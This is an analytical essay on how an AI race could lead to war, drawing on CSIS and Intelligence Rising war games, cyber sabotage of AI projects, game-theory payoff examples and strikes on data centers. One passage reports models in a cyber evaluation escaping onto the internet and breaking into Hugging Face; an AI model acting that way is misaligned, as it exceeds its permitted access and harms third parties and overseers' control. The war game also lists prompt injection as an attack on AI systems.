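In July 2026, CSIS held a war game for members of two House committees and congressional staff. It began with a Taiwan crisis and added AI as a weapon. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, the players couldn't tell at the start whether China was trying to coerce Taiwan, imposing a blockade or preparing to invade.

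Red Kraken, the AI agent playing Beijing, tried to disrupt the American transport networks that would carry troops and supplies toward Taiwan. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The others were credential targeting, misinformation, sensor manipulation, logistics optimization and prompt injection, which means tricking an AI system into following malicious instructions. A side needed three more tokens on a target than its opponent to win it.

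| Move | What the American players did | What the AI agent attacked |
|---|---|---|
| First | Spread their defenses across traditional and AI targets | West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days |
| Second | Protected the main transport hubs but left key commercial services exposed | Ports again, plus logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers with the government |
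| Third | Kept defending a broad range of targets | Undefended AI logistics software, including the data used to schedule and route cargo |

By the third move, the agent was trying to corrupt the information that Americans used to make decisions. Officials can see when a port is closed for three days, but if an attacker has tampered with the software that routes cargo, they may send supplies to the wrong place without realizing it.

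The rules helped the agent. Suppose each side had 20 tokens and the American lawmakers put two on each target. The agent would need five to win a target, so it could win four targets by ignoring the other six. It also chose its attacks after seeing the lawmakers' defenses. Their losses are therefore weak evidence of how well they would perform in a real crisis, where attackers often have to guess what their opponent has protected.

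It is also unclear whether the lawmakers would have escalated. Defense One reports that players had to consider whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse, but reporters left the room before play began, and CSIS's account doesn't include the players' decisions. CSIS describes the agent's attacks in detail but mentions no Chinese offer to end the crisis. The exercise ran only once, so it can't show how a different group would have responded.

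The attacks could still make a crisis harder to control. CSIS points out that even a three-day disruption could distract leaders as they tried to work out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or starting an attack. If they guessed wrong, they might send forces that Beijing saw as preparation for an American attack.

### A cause of war or a higher stake

AI doesn't start the crisis in any of the CSIS exercises. In the blockade scenario, Xi Jinping acts because of a long-held plan, domestic pressure or a provocation by Taiwan. In the 2026 exercise for members of Congress, AI gives China new ways to fight over an island it already claims. Intelligence Rising is the only simulation in which Chinese teams invade mainly to get chips or deny them to a rival.

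Intelligence Rising may exaggerate how much chips would motivate China to use force against Taiwan. Players in a game about AI are likely to see Taiwan mainly as a source of chips, and those representing China seldom know the Chinese government well. Chinese leaders claimed the island long before it made advanced chips. Bonny Lin, a China specialist, doubted in 2022 that chips were among Beijing's top three considerations in deciding whether to use force. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2026 that China wasn't planning to invade in 2027 and still preferred to unify with Taiwan peacefully.

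AI could still make an existing crisis more dangerous by making both sides less willing to wait. CSIS ran 20 simulations of Chinese pressure on Taiwan in fall 2021, and its *Shadow Risk* reports that American teams put off risk. A team that expected its rival to reach AGI within months might think it could no longer put off risk. Sides in the blockade games escalated when they thought they were losing around Taiwan, and in an AI race a side could think it was losing even while the situation around Taiwan was calm.

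Repeating CSIS's free-play blockade games would be a good way to measure this effect. Half the China teams would learn at the start that an American company was six months from AGI, while the others would hear nothing about AI. If the first group attacked American bases much more often, AI would be adding to the danger of war even though it hadn't caused the blockade.

### Whether dependence on the plants restrains anyone

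Both countries would suffer if Taiwan stopped making chips, which might discourage them from fighting there. But the plants could keep running for some time during a blockade. Cancian notes that the raw materials for chips are crucial but not heavy or bulky, and that planes could carry the finished chips out if China allowed it. The plants would also need priority for electricity and water, and some way to bring in hazardous chemicals.

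CSIS modeled a total blockade to see how long Taiwan's electricity would last. Taiwan runs out of natural gas by the third week, but chip production continues. By the ninth week, coal has also run out, electricity production is down to 24 percent of normal, and the chip plants stop. That leaves about two months for negotiation, during which the two sides could use continued chip exports as leverage. Attacks on Taiwan's power grid would shorten this period considerably. In one run, they cut electricity production to zero in the fifth week.

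China's dependence on Taiwan's chip plants probably restrains it less than it once did. American export controls already keep Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, so they have less to lose if the plants stop. In the earlier example, a blockade left Chinese computing power unchanged but cut American computing power after a year from 220 units to 124. Beijing would still have to weigh that gain against the damage to its trade and the risk of war.

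Some Chinese teams in Intelligence Rising invaded Taiwan, which is evidence against the idea that dependence on its chips keeps the peace. However, the chance of restarting the chip plants made an invasion more attractive to them. If players knew that captured plants would never work again, some might leave Taiwan alone, but others might still invade because their American rivals would lose the chips.

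American dependence on Taiwan's chips may give Washington a reason to fight. Beijing may not attack Taiwan if it expects the United States to defend its chip supply, but if it does attack, American forces are more likely to join the war. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities argued at the CSIS launch that the United States should stay out of a war over Taiwan, partly because it can reduce its dependence by investing in chip production elsewhere. In CNAS's 2021 chip game, Taiwan's players worried about this and refused to help build advanced plants abroad. More plants in Arizona would protect American AI companies from a blockade, but they could also make Beijing think Washington had less reason to break one.

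## Does cyber sabotage of AI projects stay below the level of war?

A government that wants to slow a rival's AI without blockading Taiwan can launch cyberattacks on the research itself. Players in Intelligence Rising did this from early in the game, and they seemed to think it broke fewer norms than military force. Near the end, though, cyber operations often decided who won or set off further attacks.

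### What an intruder might be doing

Spying on an AI project means finding out how far it has got and how it works. In a theft, the intruder goes further and copies the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that contain its abilities. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without training it. Sabotage damages the project or slows it down, either obviously, as when a data center stops working, or covertly, by making the finished model worse.

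If an American company were 12 months ahead of its Chinese rival, spying might save the rival a few weeks of research. Stealing the weights would give the rival the American model at once, though not the skill to build the next one. Sabotage that delayed the American company by six months would halve its lead. A Chinese government that cared only about the gap might accept either theft or sabotage, but sabotage delays the powerful model for everyone instead of giving it to two countries.

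The victim may be unable to tell which of these is happening, because they all begin with someone breaking into a network. An investigator who finds an intruder may learn what it has copied so far, but not what it was going to do next. In *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity*, her testimony to a House subcommittee, Harding describes how the Chinese group Volt Typhoon broke into American water, power and port systems. She said this access could let Beijing severely disrupt daily life, especially around the bases that would send troops to a war in the Pacific. Until Beijing uses the access, Americans have to infer its purpose from the choice of targets. A port's control systems hold few secrets worth stealing, so preparation for disruption is a reasonable guess. An AI company's network is harder to interpret, because it holds both secrets to steal and research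 to damage.

Quiet sabotage is even harder to recognize. Training runs go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a disappointing model could result from tampering or from a mistake by the company's own engineers. A company might overlook real sabotage, or its government might blame Beijing for a bug.

Even the attackers may not have settled on one purpose. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the teams playing China and Tencent discover that Alphabet is pursuing radically transformative AI. They launch a joint cyber operation to halt the research or put themselves in a position to steal it. If the US team had caught them halfway through, it could not have known whether they intended theft or sabotage.

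### From early espionage to the last turn

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising had the impression that players in their 43 games often used cyber operations early on to steal intellectual property or sabotage research. Companies did this too, but less than governments. States also kept using older methods. In one example, the Chinese government bribed Chinese nationals at Western AI companies to reveal research secrets.

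Teams that did their research in secret relied heavily on cyber power, because their chance of winning often depended on whether they could hack a rival or stop a rival from hacking them. The facilitators describe an American cyber operation, with help from Microsoft, against a secret Tencent project to build and deploy radically transformative AI.

Players could build cyber power through policy actions and through AI research, because the game's technologies include autonomous cyberweapons and AI that finds software flaws. In one five-player game, an experienced player representing China put large resources into secret moves from the first turn. China had poor dice rolls in the first two rounds but still ended up with a powerful cyber advantage.

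By the late game, an advantage in cyber power was often decisive. Occasionally it ended the game before anyone had built radically transformative AI. More often, the side with more cyber power stole the other side's research. The facilitators were surprised by how often one bloc led in cyber power while the other led in AI. The AI leader's government and companies could pool their cyber power to defend themselves, but a dice roll could still allow the theft to succeed.

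A theft in the final turn changed the race immediately, because a bloc that had been losing could now deploy its own advanced AI. Sometimes cyber or military attacks escalated rapidly, sometimes the theft led to negotiations, and sometimes nobody reacted and both blocs went ahead with their AI. The facilitators don't say how often each happened. They think that using cyber power late in the game makes a bad outcome for the world more likely, and that any government pursuing radically transformative AI alone should expect rivals to use cyber power against it.

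They also noticed that a military buildup could be less destabilizing than a buildup of cyber power. They suggest this is because military buildups inevitably happen in public, while a team can accumulate cyber power through private actions. A team that sees its rival's navy growing can respond before that navy is used, but it may not learn how strong its rival's hackers are until they attack.

The facilitators had the impression that participants saw cyber operations as breaking fewer norms than force. This may help explain why players used cyber operations so early. But players may judge their own hacking more leniently than a rival's. The victims' view matters more for predicting war, and the facilitators don't report it separately from the attackers' view.

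The rules also encouraged hacking, because cyber power was one of the things that could win the game for a state. Players therefore had a reason to build it up even without a particular target in mind. Real governments have similar temptations, but they aren't scored on their cyber power.

### Three attacks on American soil

Victims' reasoning is clearer in a set of games about cyberattacks on the United States. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes three crisis games at CSIS, each with a different attacker. Experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played the president's senior advisers. Nobody played the attacker, and the targets were public infrastructure, not AI projects. At the end of each game, the organizers asked the players whether the United States was at war.

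| Attacker in the scenario | Main cyberattack | Deaths | Confidence in attribution | Players who said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Power grid, in winter | A few, indirect | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Chicago's water supply, during a quarantine of Taiwan | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

The votes come from only 30 people and one run of each scenario, and they don't measure willingness to use force. Players in the Iran game immediately wanted military strikes, and some discussed overthrowing the government. Players in the Russia and China games worried about starting a third world war and spent more time looking for a response that would hurt the attacker without causing such a war.

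Of the opponents in the scenarios, Iran killed the most people, was the weakest and was the most clearly to blame, so it is impossible to say which difference mattered most. Harding and colleagues would like to run 30 to 40 more games that vary such conditions separately. They expect players to choose a strong military response only after many deaths, and to be more cautious against a powerful rival.

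If they are right, a Chinese cyberattack that delayed an American AI model and killed nobody would be unlikely to bring a military response by itself, but it might come alongside other hostile acts. Players in the China game didn't seem to think that the quarantine of Taiwan, the disruption of American military communications or the poisoned water meant war on its own, but the combination persuaded most of them. They also talked about Taiwan far more than about the attack at home, with 50 uses of the word "Taiwan" in the transcript and 11 of "Chicago". Players who would normally treat an act of AI sabotage as a crime might treat it as the opening of a war during a crisis over Taiwan.

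### Whom to blame and how hard to hit back

Uncertainty about the attacker held some players back. In the Russia game, one security firm blamed the Russian government, another blamed a group of politically motivated hackers, and the National Security Agency hadn't reached a conclusion. Some players wanted to accuse Moscow at once because they feared waiting would invite more attacks. Others thought it was too early to respond and asked how they could justify force to America's allies. One player said, "we are not sure who to impose costs against."

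Doubt about attribution may therefore keep sabotage from leading to war, at least for a while. But it doesn't protect a government that the victim wrongly blames. In the Russia game, six of the ten players were ready to say they were at war with Russia based on a low-confidence assessment.

Even when players agreed on whom to blame, they couldn't agree on what a proportional response would be. One player recommended that the group respond proportionally as soon as it had worked out what that would mean. In the China game, players considered retaliating only in cyberspace, but some asked whether Beijing would see an attack on infrastructure in China as a major escalation.

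Agreeing on what was proportional would be even harder with AI sabotage. If a cyberattack sets an American company back six months, Washington might try to set a Chinese company back six months in return. But the Chinese project may be better protected, or spread over more sites, so causing the same delay could take a much larger attack. Beijing might conclude from the size of that attack that Washington had escalated, even though Washington thought the equal delays made the two sides even.

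The president may also be unable to respond in kind when he or she wants to. Players with cyber roles in the Russia game said an operation against Russian infrastructure would probably take weeks to prepare. This frustrated others, who had assumed such weapons were ready to use. A president under pressure to do something visible might then move warships, which takes less preparation but may look to the rival like a threat of war. Players in the Russia game considered sending a carrier group or more troops to Poland, and one objected that this could lead to a miscalculation.

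### Intrusions that nobody ordered

The organizers were surprised that players didn't ask what the attacker had intended. When the organizers raised the subject, most players in all three games said that intent didn't matter. One player in the China game argued that anyone who puts lye in drinking water knows it will kill people, whatever the ultimate purpose.

If victims judge an attack by what it does, an explanation may not help much. This is a problem for supporters of MAIM, who want rivals to recognize sabotage as a limited act directed at a dangerous project. It is also a problem when an intrusion is an accident.

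According to CSIS, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that models undergoing a cyber evaluation had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, an online community for AI developers. The models were pursuing their test objective, and OpenAI had not meant them to attack anyone. The incident shows how a government could mistake an accident for an attack.

If the models had broken into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have found an American company's AI inside its systems, using stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws. Investigators might also expect to find such credentials and flaws used in an American intelligence operation. OpenAI could have explained what happened, but Chinese officials would have had to believe both the company and the White House.

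Harding recommends a policy that would leave less room for such explanations. She wants the United States to announce that it will assume any cyberattack on critical infrastructure is meant to be destructive, and respond accordingly. She also wants it to retaliate for an adversary's overall pattern of behavior, not for each attack separately. She argues that mild responses have failed to deter China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which see cyberattacks as part of a continuing contest.

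The policy might discourage deliberate attacks, because a hostile government couldn't expect to get away with a long series of small ones. But if Beijing adopted the same policy for its leading AI laboratories, it would treat an escaped American AI agent as a deliberate saboteur. Retaliating for a pattern of attacks could also surprise the other side. A government that had tampered with four training runs without consequences might expect the fifth to go unpunished, and instead face economic or military retaliation for all five.

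### Why both sides might choose sabotage

Two governments that understand each other perfectly may still choose sabotage. In the simplest version of Root's model, where each country decides only once, sabotage is the best policy for both, even though they would grow faster if they cooperated.

Here is one way this can happen, using made-up payoffs. Each country's AI project produces 10 points of growth. Sabotage lowers the attacker's growth by 1 point and the victim's by 6. If governments cared only about their own growth, neither would attack, because attacking would cut its own growth from 10 points to 9.

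But suppose each point of lead also adds half a point to the leading country's payoff and subtracts half a point from the other country's. A country that sabotages a cooperative rival then has 9 points of growth to the rival's 4. Its 5-point lead adds 2.5 points to its payoff, for a total of 11.5, and subtracts 2.5 from the rival's, leaving 1.5.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
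| **United States cooperates** | 10 each | US 1.5, China 11.5 |
| **United States sabotages** | US 11.5, China 1.5 | 3 each |

Whatever China does, the United States gains 1.5 points by choosing sabotage, and the same is true for China. Both therefore choose sabotage and get 3 points each, when they would have got 10 each if neither had. Sabotage would no longer benefit either country if each valued a one-point lead over the other at less than a fifth of a point.

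In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, a country can get ahead only by taking more risks with its own project. In Root's model, it can also do so by holding its rival back.

Root then makes the model more realistic, and the results get worse. One version adds "wonder weapons" that come with an AGI breakthrough, which would raise the value of being ahead in the example. If each point of lead added a full point to a country's payoff, sabotage would raise that payoff by 4 points instead of 1.5. Another version allows preemptive strikes, which give a government that expects an attack a reason to act first.

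Root finds that repeated play makes the competition worse. This may seem surprising, since each side can punish the other later, and in the example the prospect of retaliation should make a country cooperate. Two rounds of cooperation earn it 20 points. If it sabotages its rival in the first round and suffers retaliation in the second, it earns 11.5 and then 3, or 14.5 in total.

That reasoning assumes that the victim can still hit back. If the first attack leaves it unable to retaliate, the saboteur can attack again and earn 11.5 points twice, for a total of 23. Repeated play then favors whoever attacks first, because an early lead helps in every later round. This is one plausible reason repeated play could make an AI race less stable, though other assumptions could produce the same result.

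Retaliation also depends on attribution. The saboteur in the example gains 1.5 points immediately but loses 7 in the next round if the victim identifies it and responds. If the saboteur would otherwise return to cooperation, sabotage is worthwhile only when the chance of retaliation is below about 21 percent. Even mediocre attribution could therefore deter sabotage if the victim were willing to act on the evidence. The hesitant players in CSIS's Russia game suggest that victims won't always be willing.

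False alarms create the opposite risk. If each round carried a 10 percent chance that one side would mistake an accident for sabotage and retaliate, cooperation would have about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten rounds.

The example can also show why shared dangers could make cooperation possible, as Root finds in the last version of the model. Sabotage stops being worthwhile if each attack also loses the attacker more than 1.5 points by making a shared disaster more likely. This might happen if a damaged project cuts corners to catch up. But a supporter of MAIM could argue that sabotaging a reckless project makes disaster less likely, in which case the shared danger is a reason to attack. Which effect is larger depends on how the victim responds, and a modeler has to assume a response when setting the payoffs.

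### Whether sabotage takes the place of force

The evidence that sabotage substitutes for force is stronger for the early part of a race than for the later part. A team in Intelligence Rising that loses some research in the second turn has time to recover or retaliate in kind. In the last turn, the same setback may make it lose the game, and military force is one of the few ways left to stop another team from winning. The facilitators saw cyber operations throughout their games but usually saw military force only near the end.

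The CSIS games are somewhat reassuring about the response to a single attack. Players facing a nuclear-armed rival and relatively few deaths looked for limited responses, even though most thought they were at war. An attack on an AI project would probably kill fewer people than an attack on a city's water supply. But none of these players believed the attack had ended the United States' last chance to reach AGI first. A president who believed that might take risks that the players in the Russia and China games considered unjustified.

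Attackers may also escalate if sabotage fails. A government that tried sabotage to avoid bombing a data center will still want to stop its rival. The failed attempt may also have alerted the rival, which can now tighten its security and leave the attacker fewer options short of force. If Mazarr is right that the threat of sabotage isn't credible, governments that rely on that threat may soon have to choose between giving up and using force.

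An exercise could test whether sabotage substitutes for force or leads to it. All the groups would start one turn before a rival deploys its AI. Some trailing teams would have no cyber option, some would have one that works, and some would have one that the facilitator has secretly decided will fail. If teams with no cyber option used force more often than teams whose sabotage worked, sabotage would be substituting for force. If teams whose sabotage failed used force more often than teams that never had the option, attempting sabotage would be making war more likely. The organizers should also count the victims' military responses, because successful sabotage could keep the attacker from using force but still start a war if the victim retaliates.

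## Can strikes on data centers and chip plants stay limited?

A government that can't stop a rival's AI project by hacking it can still fire missiles at the data centers. In "quite a few games" of Intelligence Rising, the runner-up attacked to keep the leader from reaching radically transformative AI, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues call "bad losers". The attacker was usually China acting with Tencent, or the United States acting with Alphabet or Microsoft.

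The label covers hacking as well as physical force, and the facilitators' example is a Chinese cyber operation. "Quite a few" is their impression of 43 games, so we can't use it to calculate how often a trailing team bombed a data center.

### When the runner-up turns to force

A trailing team feared for its autonomy as the leader prepared to deploy its AI, and sometimes it also worried about safety. If the leading companies took too few precautions, the opposing government sometimes launched a kinetic attack, meaning one with physical weapons. This could happen when that government valued safety measures differently or put national security ahead of AI safety. These attacks were more common from China when the race had narrowed to two American companies that were neglecting safety to beat each other.

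A Chinese team in that position may fear an AI that obeys Washington, or one that obeys nobody. A guarantee of autonomy would ease only the first fear, and convincing safety tests only the second.

When both governments mostly left the race to companies, American companies had a better chance of finishing first, but this sometimes provoked a violent response from China. When Washington partnered with its AI companies, the companies often kept the final say over deployment, so American troops would be defending a project whose launch date the president didn't control.

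The facilitators judged that military conflict never improved how a game ended, a firmer conclusion than most of their findings. But teams were probably most likely to fight in games that were already going badly, so comparing those games with peaceful ones would make war look more harmful than it was.

### A promise that nobody can enforce

Even a generous offer may not prevent an attack. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 article by James Fearon, explains why. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. But a state that is growing stronger can't guarantee that it will keep to that division, which is known as the commitment problem. It may accept fair terms now and demand better ones later, and a declining state that foresees this may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

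Suppose the United States and China are dividing influence worth 100 points a year for ten years. If they fought now, each could expect to get half the total, or 500 points, but lose 100 to the war, leaving 400. A deal that gave China 45 points a year and the United States 55 would be better for both, since China would get 450 and the United States 550.

Now suppose the United States will have AGI after the first year and could then cut China's share to 10 points a year. If it did, China would get 45 points in the first year and 90 over the other nine, or 135 in total. Even if the United States gave China all 100 points in the first year, China's total would be only 190. China would rather fight now and get 400, although both governments know that the deal would be better if it held.

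*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could make such promises more believable. It argues that the United States might not need to reassure its adversaries completely, because greater confidence that a dominant United States wouldn't mistreat them might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. In the example, Beijing accepts the deal if it is more than about 84 percent sure that Washington will keep it.

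Adversaries may also wait if they expect the American advantage to be temporary. If China expected to catch up after one bad year and return to 45 points a year, it would get 415 points from waiting, slightly more than from war. The same paper warns that its mechanisms would probably not fully reassure adversaries if the United States did want to dominate them.

### Which belief changes the decision

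A strike on a few data centers would do less harm than a general war and might only delay the rival. Suppose China sees a 60 percent chance that the United States will gain a decisive lead if nobody interferes, and expects to lose 100 points if that happens. A strike has a 50 percent chance of delaying the American project by 12 months, and each month of delay would lower the chance of a decisive lead by 3 percentage points. China would lose 20 points from American retaliation whether or not the strike succeeded.

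A successful strike would lower the chance of a decisive lead from 60 to 24 percent, which is worth 36 points to Beijing. Since the strike works only half the time, its expected benefit is 18 points. That is less than the 20 points Beijing would lose to retaliation, so it waits. In the table, one belief changes at a time.

| Beijing's belief | Expected benefit | Cost of retaliation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
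| As above | 18 | 20 | Wait |
| The strike has a 60 percent chance of succeeding | 21.6 | 20 | Strike |
| Success brings an 18-month delay | 27 | 20 | Strike |
| Retaliation would cost 10 points | 18 | 10 | Strike |
| Falling behind would cost 200 points | 36 | 20 | Strike |

Any of these beliefs can change the decision, but leaders probably differ most on how much they would lose by falling behind. If a leader expects to lose only 30 points, even a strike certain to remove the whole danger isn't worthwhile, because it saves 18 points and loses 20. If a leader expects to lose 1,000 points, a strike with a 50 percent chance of causing a six-week delay is worthwhile, because it saves 22.5 points, more than the 20 it loses.

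RAND's six runs of Two Moonshots offer some support for this, since players who expected a first-mover advantage favored more aggressive responses. But Predd and colleagues describe aggressive responses in general and don't single out missile strikes.

The example treats the harm from retaliation as fixed, but a strike might also start a general war. Suppose Beijing thinks such a war would be as bad as falling behind. The strike lowers the chance of falling behind by 18 percentage points on average. If it also creates more than an 18 percent chance of general war, Beijing should wait, no matter how much it fears falling behind. A leader who expects ruin from falling behind will therefore attack only if he also believes the strike will probably stay limited, so persuading leaders that strikes can stay limited may make strikes more likely.

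### What RAND's study concluded

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (RAND's version is titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*), Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied research on preventive war to three scenarios to assess whether the race to AGI could tempt states into war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. These conclusions are analysts' judgments rather than results from a game with players.

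Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the study's four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. The first is the expected shift in the balance of power. The second is how well each way of preventing that shift would work, and the third is what a government would lose by trying it. These two correspond roughly to the delay and the retaliation in the example above. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. A government that expects to fight anyway has less reason to be deterred by retaliation.

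According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect these changes to come quickly and the first mover's advantage to last. By the same account, leaders might risk an attack if they thought force could save them from their enemies without causing a general war that ended just as badly.

Clark thinks people who advise governments face a dilemma, because keeping leaders ignorant of what powerful AI could do seems irresponsible, but leaders who take it seriously may be more likely to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. This complacency may leave them unprepared for rogue AI, but it makes preventive war less likely.

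Researchers disagree about the effect of uncertainty. Sarah Kreps, in a volume with colleagues, argues that when states can't tell what a rival is building or why, they assume the worst, and striking early can become rational. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* finds that uncertainty could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but that leaders may also hesitate to take great risks when they don't know how large or how close the danger is.

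RAND's conclusion about monopolies seems to contradict the "bad losers" pattern, in which the trailing side attacks. One plausible explanation is that a trailing state would have to risk war based on a forecast, while a state with AGI already knows AGI is possible and may have new weapons that limit the damage from retaliation.

The design of Intelligence Rising may also hide attacks by the leader. Teams often reach radically transformative AI on the final turn, so the winner has no time left to attack a rival that is about to catch up. The organizers could test RAND's conclusion by continuing some games for two turns after the first team deploys its AI and counting who attacks whom.

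### What a strike destroys and what survives

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) says that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would push the project's total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and expanding an underground site would be prohibitively difficult if the project later needed ten times as many chips.

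Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, has confirmed that Iranian drones damaged its Gulf data centers in March 2026. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) quotes AWS as saying that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a third site, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires did further damage.

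Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* explains why Amazon's backups weren't enough. Each AWS region has several zones with separate power and cooling, so that the others can take over if one fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirati region. Several large banks and other businesses reported disruptions. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the Bahrain site because it handled work for the US military. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

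The March strikes on AWS facilities did lasting but local damage. AP reports only limited disruption, unlike the worldwide outages from AWS software failures, and the company told customers to move their work to other regions. But the damaged facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Some customers' data was permanently lost, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran also claimed to have destroyed the hub with cruise missiles in July, but that claim lacks the kind of confirmation AWS gave for the March strikes.

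The attacks also made the Gulf a riskier place to build. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of a planned Emirati complex, had still not signed a lease, and that the deal appeared stalled. Emirati officials have suggested building underground or placing drone defenses near the sites. AI data centers are usually larger than the facilities Iran hit, which makes them easier targets, and each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion.

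A strike can therefore put a site out of action for months but delay its owner's AI by much less. Suppose a company has three months of training left and loses 40 percent of its computing power. If it can move the training run to its remaining sites, the rest of the training will take five months instead of three. In the earlier example, each month of delay lowered the risk by 3 percentage points, so a 50 percent chance of a two-month delay is worth 3 points to Beijing. Beijing still loses 20 points from retaliation.

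Moving the run requires a surviving copy of the model's weights. Customers lost data in the Gulf, so a company can't assume that a copy will survive. But the weights of even a very large model fit on a few disks, and a laboratory can keep copies on another continent. Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, so destroying the data center where it was trained may achieve little once training is finished.

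Spreading the work over many sites, as Frelinger and Mueller recommend, makes a small strike even less useful. If each attack has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, an attacker has only about an 11 percent chance of destroying all ten of ten sites. The attacker could improve those odds by firing several missiles at each site, but the victim might then see the attack as the start of a general war. Dispersal could therefore discourage an attack, but any attack that did come would probably be larger.

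A strike on chip plants, like a blockade of Taiwan, would do little to stop a company that was three months from AGI. Over several years it could do more harm than the loss of a data center, because advanced plants take years to replace. It would also hurt companies in uninvolved countries. The main plants are in Taiwan, so bombing them would mean attacking a third party and perhaps starting the war over the island that both sides feared. Chinese teams in Intelligence Rising tried to capture the plants, so their games offer little evidence of how Washington would respond if Beijing destroyed them.

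### How the victim might respond

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. The attacks in the Gulf are a poor guide to how either would react to a strike on its own territory. Those attacks hit American property in other countries, and the war had already started, since the United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran a day earlier.

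CSIS's blockade games are also a poor guide to whether strikes on data centers and chip plants would stay limited. Some players bombed the Chinese mainland, but they weren't targeting AI projects, and the rules kept them from facing nuclear retaliation, which a real president would fear most.

A missile strike is also harder for the victim to leave unanswered than quiet sabotage. Local residents will film a burning data center, and radar and satellites will probably show where the missiles came from. The president would have to respond to an attack that the whole country had seen.

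Whether strikes stay limited would probably depend partly on how many people they kill. A remote data center might have a few dozen people on site at night, while a large chip plant employs thousands and stores hazardous chemicals. Accidental deaths could matter as much as intended ones. In CSIS's cyberattack games, most of the 30 players said the attacker's intent didn't matter, so an apology for accidentally hitting a dormitory might not help.

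A strike also gives the victim a reason to hurry. If it adds two months to a training run, the company can recover some of that time by skipping safety tests. The company may also want to use its AI before another attack destroys the chips that run it. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw this incentive in their games, but it is hard to tell how much the fighting mattered, because teams didn't delay deployment for safety in peacetime either.

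A strike meant to prevent a reckless deployment could cause one by pushing the victim to rush its model into use. The risk is greatest late in the race, when the model is nearly finished. If the attacker struck a year earlier, the victim would have less to deploy, but the attacker would have weaker evidence that a strike was necessary.

### The case that limits can hold

Supporters of MAIM think remote sites and clear warnings could keep a strike from leading to war. For example, Washington could warn Beijing that it would destroy one named site if a forbidden project continued, then strike only that site. Beijing would lose an expensive building but few lives, and would know how to avoid another strike.

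Some past attacks have stopped short of a wider war. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq did not strike back at the time. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran. After the attack, it also put much more effort into a secret nuclear weapons program, which is the kind of rush that critics of strikes fear.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a closer precedent because both have nuclear weapons. India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan, and the two countries attacked each other's air bases before agreeing to a ceasefire after four days. Nuclear powers can evidently bomb each other's territory and then stop. But neither government believed that the ceasefire would leave it permanently at the other's mercy. A Chinese government that expected an American company to build AGI within months might believe this, because a ceasefire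 would give the company time to finish.

Governments could agree beforehand that some targets are off limits. India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January. A similar agreement on data centers would put into practice Mazarr's proposal that Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Supporters of MAIM would object that it protects reckless projects as well as safe ones. It would also face the commitment problem, because a government that came to expect ruin from its rival's AI could break the agreement and use the rival's list to choose targets.

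## Does the nuclear threshold hold when the stake is a lead in AI?

A government that fears losing the race for AGI, or has just lost its data centers to missiles, can send signals with its nuclear weapons without using them in an attack. It can put bombers on alert, move warheads forward, carry out a test or warn that it is considering a nuclear attack. None of these signals crosses the nuclear threshold. Some counts of "nuclear use" in games combine threats with actual attacks, which makes the threshold look weaker than it was.

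Simulated AI races provide little direct evidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report nuclear use in a few of their 43 games of Intelligence Rising but give no count, and RAND's exercises have no opposing team to threaten. Better evidence comes from war games over Taiwan, experiments on nuclear decisions, and a tournament between language models, though none of them made a lead in AI the stake.

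### Teams that were losing over Taiwan

CSIS's *Confronting Armageddon* (2024), by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, covers 15 runs of a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. CSIS and MIT had played an earlier version without nuclear weapons, but in this one they let both sides use them. Fang (2024) reports in *China, US Could Go to Nuclear War Over Chinese Invasion of Taiwan* that teams used nuclear weapons in eight of the 15 games. The Chinese team used them first in seven games and the American team in one.

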